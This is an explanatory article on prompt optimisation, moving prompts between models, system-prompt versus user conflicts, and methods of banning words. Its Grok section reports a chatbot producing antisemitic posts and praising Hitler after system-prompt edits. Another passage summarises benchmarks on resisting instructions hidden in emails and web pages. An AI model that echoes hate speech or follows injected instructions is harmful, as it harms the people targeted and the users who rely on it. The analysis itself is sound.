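The examples must also contain the information the prompt lacks. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tested requests that left out important details, such as whether code should preserve the order of a list. Performance dropped by up to 95.3%, and existing optimisers recovered hardly any of the loss. An optimiser can learn a rule that applies to the whole task, but not what one user wanted and didn't mention.

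A small scoring set causes a further problem. Suppose an optimiser tries $k$ prompts that are all exactly as good as the starting prompt. Some will score higher by luck, and the optimiser will pick the luckiest. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the gain it will seem to have made as

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

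where $n$ is the number of scoring questions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a prompt's score and the starting prompt's. In one of their runs $\sigma$ was 0.24, with 50 questions and 20 rounds of scoring, which gives 8.3 points. The optimiser had reported a gain of 6 points, and on new questions only 0.4 remained. The formula is rough, because successive prompts resemble each other and so give luck fewer chances. Still, halving this noise takes four times as many scoring questions.

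### Gains on new questions

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which writes a document of advice to put before the task, on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They tested the results on questions not used in the optimisation. On a mathematics benchmark, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% on Qwen. The DeepSeek gain came mainly from getting complete answers in a form that the marking program could read, while Qwen solved more of the problems.

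On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one text, neither optimiser helped either model. GEPA found nothing better than the starting prompt on Qwen and returned it unchanged. SkillOpt raised the score there from 0.620 to 0.776 on its selection questions, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. GEPA had earlier made its largest gain on GPT-4.1 Mini on HotpotQA, from 38 to 69. The two results are compatible because that system had to search for its documents, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question.

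All of these runs began from a minimal prompt. In a pilot that began from a carefully written one, neither optimiser found an improvement. Any careful prompt would therefore probably achieve part of the published gains over a one-line prompt.

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six optimisers, not including GEPA, only 20 training questions each, an amount they consider realistic for most developers. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of 72 runs ended with a prompt that scored below a plain request on 100 new questions. All six optimisers did better than the plain request on one task, which was to grade answers against a rubric and return the result as JSON. They gained up to 6.8 points there because Haiku could produce JSON but wrote ordinary prose unless the prompt asked for it. On the other three tasks, which accepted free text, the best gains were between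 0.6 and 1.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a small check before optimisation. The developer writes 10 to 20 prompts, tries them on 20 questions, and optimises only if the best one beats the plain request by more than 2 points. The check separated the one good task from the other three in their data, but the threshold looks too low. By the formula above, 20 equally good prompts would produce an apparent gain of about 5.5 points on 20 questions even if $\sigma$ were only 0.1.

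An optimised prompt can raise the average score and still break cases that used to work, which matters to a company whose customers rely on them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted which answers changed when an optimiser revised a prompt for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 Mini. In five of nine set-ups, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change in the number correct. In one case, as many as 17 answers switched between right and wrong, but the total changed by only one question.

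GEPA improved a single AI agent on all five tasks in *MAS-PromptBench*, a benchmark from 2026. When several agents worked together, its effects ranged from large gains to severe drops.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* that people have to repeat the work of writing a prompt whenever the model changes, even if the new model is only a different size or a later version of the old one. In their tests on extracting facts from text, optimisers could write prompts about as good as human ones, which would reduce that work.

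The benefit of a tuned prompt varies widely when the prompt is moved to another model. Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average gain was 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles. Of these, 31 helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

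Other tuned prompts transferred poorly between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) covers every pairing of 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Using a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did very well on that model, scoring 100% on algebra problems. But on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a handwritten prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning beat it on both tests. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so the tests were probably small.

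These results make sense if a tuned prompt contains two kinds of material. Information about the task, such as GEPA's advice to search for the missing part of a question, is useful to any model that lacks it. The rest corrects one model's habits, which another model may not share. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, asking for JSON raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by several points, but when they repeated the grading task on Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six optimisers beat the plain request. The FormatSpread experiment found that even a neutral choice, such as layout, may not carry over between models.

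A correction can make answers worse once a newer model works well without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts often prescribe too many steps, because earlier models needed more guidance. With GPT-5.5, the same instructions can add noise or make answers mechanical. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and to start again from the smallest prompt that works. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlighted this warning in April 2026. The guide for GPT-5.6 already has new migration steps, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* directs developers to a separate prompting page for each current Claude model.

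Coding agents can do some of the rewriting. OpenAI provides instructions they can use to update a project for GPT-5.6. The developer still has to test whether the new prompts work, so a scoring set remains useful long after the prompt it helped to write is obsolete. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. Its engineers run a fixed set of tests, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until all the tests pass. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

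## The Grok system prompt failure of July 2025

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies. xAI blamed a few old lines that a code change had added to the system prompt.

X users call on Grok by writing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in the thread. Its prompt had already caused trouble in May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

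### From the new lines to the shutdown

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added new lines to the published prompt, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. The lines instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". By Tuesday morning, users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right. Lucas Hansen, a programmer, attributed the tilt to the new instructions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

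xAI had also updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. On Tuesday, Grok linked Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism", called itself "MechaHitler" and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update. It also removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

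On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI replaced the underlying model, Grok 3, with Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident. Late on Friday the company apologised for "horrific behavior" and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

### Two accounts of the cause

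The first press reports pointed to the published line about politically incorrect claims, based on its wording and timing. The timing fits the rightward tilt better than it fits the praise of Hitler, which came only after the code update, when the new lines had been public for about 31 hours.

xAI blamed the update itself, which it said had brought back deprecated instructions, meaning ones it no longer intended to use. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's statement, lists eleven of them. xAI said it had run ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour stops, and had found three lines responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect that in its response. The third told it to reply like a human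 and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user, and to reinforce any leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. xAI gave no results from its ablations. It said that it tests both the model and the bot's prompt before release. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), a group of US lawmakers asked whether those tests had shown any warning signs and what checks the company had introduced after the incident in May.

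*xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". Johnston said that in one of the most widely shared cases, Grok started the antisemitism in a thread with no earlier bigoted post and continued while several users pushed back. This is a good argument against the idea that Grok only echoed other people, but a weaker one against xAI's full account, in which the company also blames the line about causing offence.

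The two accounts can both be partly true. The old lines and the new ones came from separate sets of instructions, and Grok may have received both at once. If it took both to cause the behaviour, removing the old lines would have stopped it, and an ablation limited to those lines would have made them look solely responsible. xAI's statement doesn't mention the published line. The company restored a similar line within days, so it evidently did not consider that line the main cause, but by then it was running a different model.

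The timing suggests that xAI's account better explains the sudden escalation on 8 July. Neither account explains why Grok wrote over the holiday weekend, before the new lines appeared on GitHub, that Jewish executives "still dominate" the big Hollywood studios. xAI published prompts by hand, so it may have put the new lines into use before publishing them, or the model may have written such things without any new instruction.

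### How an instruction reaches further than intended

Unlike a logit bias, which applies to specified tokens, an instruction in ordinary language has no fixed scope. The model's interpretation of the whole context determines which cases the instruction covers and how it combines with other instructions.

The line about tone was under the heading "Formatting", in the same list as an instruction to reply in the language of the post, so whoever wrote it was probably thinking about style. Matching the tone would do no harm in a friendly thread about cooking, but in a thread full of antisemitic jokes, the easiest way to do it is to write another one. The prompt also included instructions to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality, but it didn't specify which instruction should take priority when they conflicted. The incident in May was similar. According to xAI, the unauthorised edit called for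 a specific response on one political topic, yet Grok raised that topic under unrelated posts.

To measure the effect of the published edits, New York Times reporters asked Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk presumably did not want the leftward shift, since he had complained that Grok was too "woke". The test covered only published prompts, so it does not show whether the deprecated lines caused the posts about Hitler.

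### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model follows the system prompt when the user's message conflicts with it. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. For each combination, they put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the two, which gave 1,200 cases. A program checked which instruction each answer followed.

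The table shows the share of answers that followed the instruction, first with no conflict and then when the instruction was in the system prompt and a request conflicted with it. For the "emphasised" column, the system prompt also required the model to always follow the instruction. For the last column, the team labelled both the instruction and the request and stated which label had priority.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Emphasised | Labelled and ranked |
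|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 71.4% |

When the user's message contained two conflicting instructions and gave neither priority, all six models also followed the instruction to use lowercase more often than the one to use capitals, and the instruction to write more than ten sentences more often than the one to write fewer than five. They seldom pointed out the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of its answers.

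These results somewhat overstate the problem. Users could reasonably expect to choose the length and capitalization of an answer, and it is not alarming for a model to give a user the short answer they asked for. Labelling both instructions helped a great deal, but it is rarely practical because a developer cannot label a request that a user has not written yet.

Newer models do much better on a test closer to real products. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The system prompts set limits, such as forbidden words, topics or actions. The models kept to these limits in 84.6% of cases on average, GPT-5.4 in 98.3% and Qwen3 235B in 60.4%. Models stayed on permitted topics 97.1% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

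Adding instructions to ignore attempts to override a rule also raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on requests that directly challenged the rule. The average was 85.0% when the system prompt also prescribed how to refuse, but that score counts answers that followed the rule without giving the prescribed refusal as failures.

The benchmark also includes instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as emails and web pages. Other people's posts in an X thread are arguably closer to such material than to a request from the user. Grok 4.20, a later model than the one involved in July 2025, followed the system prompt over the user in 92.7% of cases but resisted hidden instructions in only 61.2%. Its resistance rose from 31.0% when the system prompt had no warning about such material to 63.7% with a brief warning and 88.9% with a detailed one.

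Not every model gives the system prompt priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how eight instruction-tuned models handle conflicting system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, though its hidden states indicated which instruction it would follow. Editing those states raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts.

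If xAI's account is correct, always giving the system prompt priority would not have prevented the July posts. The instruction about tone was part of the system prompt, and following it meant taking cues from whoever had posted in the thread.

### Repair by editing the prompt

Controlling Grok through prompts also made the failure quick to repair. xAI deleted the old instructions and then tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the failure. The repair did not require retraining, and Grok was posting on X again within days.

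*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces three rounds of edits to one of Grok's published prompts within a week. The log shows the "politically incorrect" line being removed on 9 July, a day later than NPR reported, possibly because of time zones. On 12 July a new line again allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. Another version of the prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" and allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question.

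On 15 July, xAI edited the system prompt to address problems in Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. It also sometimes searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion, although its system prompt did not instruct it to. To suppress this habit, xAI added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, and said it intended to correct the model itself as well. A second line instructed Grok to avoid searching when a question concerned its own identity, and xAI later had to add the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025).

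Because xAI published Grok's system prompts, reporters noticed the new lines within a day, the Times could run old versions, and Willison could establish that a line xAI blamed was missing from the published prompt. But a published prompt is only useful as a record if it matches the text the model receives, and in July it did not. Willison therefore recommended that xAI update the public files automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

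Outsiders can detect some unpublished changes from the answers alone. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, repeatedly ask a model the same open-ended questions before and after a possible change. Their program turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the vectors for each period. It then shuffles the answers between the two periods many times to see how often chance alone produces averages as far apart. In a test using a real Grok 4 system prompt, the method found all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where nothing had changed. The method can't identify what changed, and an update to the model itself could produce the same signal.

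Grok's answers shifted again that autumn. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which Grok 4 scored ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with high scores meaning approval. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The mean through the developer interface stayed at 24.8, which suggests that xAI had changed something specific to the website. A post that Musk shared attributed the shift to the system prompt, but xAI published no documentation of the change.

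*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts from four community collections, recommends that developers treat prompts like other software configuration by keeping every version, rerunning a fixed set of tests after each edit, and scanning for outdated references and contradictory instructions. Such checks might have caught the deprecated lines, but only if xAI had run them on the fully assembled prompt, because the code added those lines after the published file was reviewed.

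## OpenAI's goblin instruction and the other way to ban a word

xAI repaired Grok by deleting lines from its system prompt. In April 2026, OpenAI dealt with a far more harmless fault by adding one. The system prompt for Codex, its coding agent, contained a rule that GPT-5.5 should never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The rule appeared twice in the same words, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. The explanation followed on 29 April, in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

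### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked for it to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming until use of the words increased even more with GPT-5.4.

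This time OpenAI found that most of the mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness, which partly explains the difference.

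The rest came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, and found that the reward was higher for those containing the words in 76.2% of the datasets. It had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose in outputs with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without it.

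OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Some of its outputs then become examples for later fine-tuning, which makes the tic more common still. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the tic words, which explains the odd list in the Codex rule. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the tic disappeared, so its account rests on correlations, though strong ones.

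### What the rule could fix

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured mentioning creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

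A rule in the Codex system prompt could take effect immediately on a finished model, but only in Codex. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that GPT-5.5 became available on 24 April to outside developers, who write their own system prompts, so the Codex rule did not cover their software. Gizmodo describes chat logs posted by a Google employee, Barron Roth, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 in other software used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently where a person might write "thingy".

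The habit also remained in the model's weights. OpenAI published a command for anyone who wanted the creatures back. It deletes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's instructions, which removes both copies of the rule, and then starts Codex. OpenAI gave no figures on how well the rule worked, so its likely effect has to be judged from experiments on similar instructions.

### How well models obey "do not mention"

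An instruction to avoid a word usually has to name it, which puts the word into the model's input. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how often this goes wrong with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The test used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability $P_0$ that the model would give that answer with no restriction. Then Rana added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt. The following curve fits the 40,000 results:

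$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

This gives a violation rate of 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have used, 17% at $P_0 = 0.5$, and 45% for a word the model was certain to use. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Most failures happened because the instruction had too little effect. Among prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average where the model complied and by only 0.19 where it did not. The instruction backfired less often, raising the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

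The banned word is harder to avoid in Rana's test than in the goblin case, because "Paris" has no good one-word substitute, while a writer can replace a goblin in a metaphor with almost anything or leave out the metaphor. So the low end of the curve is probably the better guide to Codex.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether banning a word backfires in nine open models. Their 5,000 prompts each gave a topic, an instruction not to mention a word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The forbidden word tended to become more probable right after the instruction. Filler on the same topic strengthened the effect, and repetitive filler weakened it. The largest instruction-following model in the set, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no effect. They measured probabilities, not written answers, and several of the models had not been trained to follow instructions.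 The comparison prompts also left out the whole instruction, so the increase may come from the word appearing in the prompt rather than from the ban.

A month of real use gives a better idea of what a list like OpenAI's can do. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes Lita, a Japanese chat companion that the two ran for nine colleagues on an open model with 80 billion parameters. Lita's prompt at first had one line telling it not to sound like a poem. Its messages were still poetic, so Ikeda added a list of forbidden expressions with worked examples. The listed expressions then appeared in about 1% of Lita's messages, compared with 17.4% of the entries in a sort of diary that the same model kept without the rule.

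Related words that were not on the list were more persistent. Lita used words for sounds and other sensations a little over twice as often as the human participants, relative to text length, and one participant complained of its fixation on sound. The ellipsis was on the list but still appeared in 13.0% of replies. The diary is an imperfect comparison because its prompt invited reflection. The diary also contained about twice as many sensory words as the messages, so the rule may have reduced sensory words in the messages too. By analogy, OpenAI's rule would nearly eliminate the six creatures it names from Codex's output, but the phrase "other animals or creatures" would work less well.

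### Banning the tokens

The developer can instead make the word impossible to write by giving its tokens a logit_bias of −100, which divides a token's odds by about $10^{43}$ at every step. Unlike the instruction, this cannot fail as long as the developer has found the right tokens.

A tokenizer may treat "goblin", "Goblin" and "GOBLIN" as different tokens, and may use three more when a space precedes the word. That makes six forms to ban, or twelve with the plural, and 72 for the six creatures that OpenAI named. If the list misses a form such as "Goblin", the model may produce that one instead, because the probability of the banned tokens is redistributed among the remaining tokens. The list also has to be rebuilt for every model with a different tokenizer.

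Some of the 72 forms will not be single tokens. If a tokenizer splits "goblin" into "gob" and "lin", banning "gob" could also block "goblet" and "gobble", and banning "lin" would affect every word that contains that token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may be split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" then rules out every other word that starts with that token. Even if "goblin" is a single token, the model may still be able to build the word from smaller tokens that are not banned. *Antislop* also cites a 2023 study of machine translation in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or closely related forms.

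A list of banned tokens also can't include a catch-all like "other creatures". If the model has learned to mention whimsical monsters, it can still write "imp" or "kobold" instead.

The damage from shared pieces grows with the length of the list. Paech and colleagues wanted to rid Google's Gemma 3 12B of its clichés, such as the name Elara, which it used in stories about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. They applied a bias of −100 to lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words and phrases and had GPT-5 grade the resulting stories. The model scored 67.8 out of 100 without a ban and 28 with the longest list, which left its text full of repetition and misspellings. Paech and colleagues consider the method unusable even at 2,000 entries. A goblin list would do much less harm because it would be much shorter.

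The lack of exceptions is a bigger problem for Codex, since someone may be using it to program a fantasy game. OpenAI's rule allows for this, but a bias of −100 does not. A weaker bias partly solves the problem because it removes a smaller share of the word's probability where that probability is close to 100%. Suppose "goblin" is a single token with a probability of 1% in an idle metaphor and 99% where the user's game clearly requires it.

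| Bias | Idle metaphor | Required by the game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| −2 | 0.14% | 93% |
| −5 | 0.007% | 40% |
| −100 | 0% | 0% |

A bias of −5 nearly eliminates the metaphor but also ruins the game. A bias of −2 seems a fair compromise for a single mention, but the effect compounds, and the model has a less than 50% chance of getting ten required uses of "goblin" in a row right.

### Checking whole words

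Paech and colleagues avoid much of this with a program that lets the model write freely until a complete banned word or phrase appears. The program then goes back to the first token of the banned text, reduces that token's probability, and draws again. "Cat" therefore remains available until "atonic" follows it. The reduction is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, this amounts to subtracting about $23s$ from the token's logit at that one position.

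A second rule creates the exceptions by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leading token's. In one of the paper's examples, the user requests an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the list, $s$ at 0.2 and the fraction at one tenth. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005, about a twentieth of that, so the program discards "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry". With $s$ at 0.4, the program suppressed 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

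Going back and drawing again reduced the rate of text production by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Banning the names of a handful of creatures should slow it much less, because the program would seldom have to go back.

Paech and colleagues also trained the bans into the model. At each place where the program had gone back, they adjusted the weights so that the model preferred suitable alternatives to the first token of the banned text. Depending on the length of the list, this removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns from Gemma 3 12B's output, with almost no change in the quality score and no loss of speed. This method is the closest published counterpart to OpenAI's repair through training.

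### A comparison on Taboo cards

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with token bans on the same forbidden words. The test used 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using several obvious related words. The instruction told the model to avoid the forbidden words and any word with the same root. One form of token ban blocked, from the start, every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word's stem. Another checked each word after the model completed it and went back if necessary, much like Paech and colleagues' program. The table shows the share of descriptions that broke none of the game's rules.

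| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked from the start | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Blocking tokens from the start kept all forbidden words and related words out of every description. It still scored below 100%, mainly because models sometimes wrote the word they were supposed to describe. Neither the instruction nor the ban covered that word, because Candussio and colleagues wanted to see how often the models would use it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used it in 17.5% of its descriptions under either form of token ban, compared with 3.1% under the instruction.

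People don't always avoid forbidden words either. When volunteers described cards spontaneously, 82.1% of their descriptions avoided the forbidden words and all related forms, compared with 97.5% when they had time to think. Reasoning similarly raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with the instruction from 72.2% to 97.4%. The leading closed models also reason before they answer, so a plain rule about goblins probably works better on them than Rana's results for a small model suggest.

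Blocking from the start also removed harmless tokens. It removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of about 262,000. On one card it removed 2,171, because the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The program blocked every token that began like those words, including the word for "width". Of the descriptions that people examined, 6.35% of those written under the token bans drifted into another language, while those written under the instruction stayed in Italian.

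Nevertheless, people guessed the word from 38.1% of the descriptions written under a token ban and only 23.4% of those written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes models overcautious and vague, while the ban leads them to more precise paraphrases. Leaks may account for some of the difference, because the word is easy to guess from a description that includes it.

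OpenAI sensibly chose an instruction, because an occasional unwanted "goblin" does no harm and users who need the word should get it. A token ban is better for a word that has no legitimate use and must never appear, such as the secret code name of an unreleased product.

### Who can still use these controls

Anthropic withdrew the temperature, top-p and top-k settings with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. None of these settings could target a particular word, so their removal did not itself take away a way to ban "goblin". According to AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, Anthropic's rationale was that the settings were a poor way to control behaviour and that prompting is more reliable. The passage it quotes from Anthropic's migration guide advises developers to omit the settings and guide the model with prompts, which supports only part of that account.

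AI Beat objects that much existing software sets the temperature to zero for consistent answers and would stop working. Anthropic's own service does return an error. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says it ignores the settings instead, so a program keeps running but its temperature setting has no effect.

The restriction has since become stricter. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude Opus 5, the current Python library does not define the three settings. In October 2026, Anthropic released an API version that rejects requests containing any of them, even at the default value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields*. Developers can stay on the previous version, but newer models reject non-default values there too.

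Anthropic does offer a setting called effort, which influences how much the model thinks before and while it answers. It added a new effort level on the day it launched Opus 4.7. Effort does not control wording, and according to the Opus 5 guide, lowering it does not reliably shorten the visible answer. Developers who want short answers should ask for them in the prompt. Opus 5 also lets developers insert system instructions partway through a conversation, so they can repeat a rule late in a long exchange.

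OpenAI's reasoning models restrict logit_bias as well as the sampling settings. This may be because a bias applied at every step would also distort the hidden reasoning, though that is a guess about OpenAI's motives. A model that could not write "goblin" in its reasoning would have trouble working out whether the user needed the word. Candussio and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the reasoning unrestricted and blocking tokens only in the final description.

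To keep a word out of free text, customers of these closed models depend mainly on the prompt. They can also search the finished answer for "goblin" and request another if it appears. Rana recommends such filtering for words that a model strongly tends to use. If 5% of answers broke the rule and each attempt were independent, only one in 400 would still break it after a second try. Retries require extra requests, and the software cannot display an answer until the model has finished it. A simple search also cannot tell whether "goblin" is an idle metaphor or part of a fantasy game.

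Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, can use every method described here, from a fixed bias to retraining, but they have to operate the model and build the list. Users of GPT-5.5 in Codex can delete the goblin rule, but if they want a stricter ban, they can only write another instruction or check the output afterwards.

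## Steering with labelled text in GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

A list of words cannot capture an attribute such as toxicity, though it was enough for OpenAI's goblins. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "her" or "his". Neither is toxic, but "her" makes a violent continuation much more likely. GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, three methods from 2020 and 2021, learn such differences from labelled texts.

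### Bayes' rule for the next token

Let $x_{<t}$ be the text so far, $v$ a candidate for the next token and $a$ the attribute. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $v$ in a text that will have the attribute:

$$P(v \mid x_{<t}, a) = P(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{P(a \mid x_{<t}, v)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for $v$. The numerator of the fraction is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if $v$ comes next. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

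$$P(v \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot P(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$$

Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the text has a 0.2 chance of turning out polite after the first token and a 0.9 chance after the second. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of leading to polite text gives 0.12 and 0.36, so the second token has a probability of 75% after rescaling. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so this is equivalent to adding $\log P(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$ to the logit of each token $v$.

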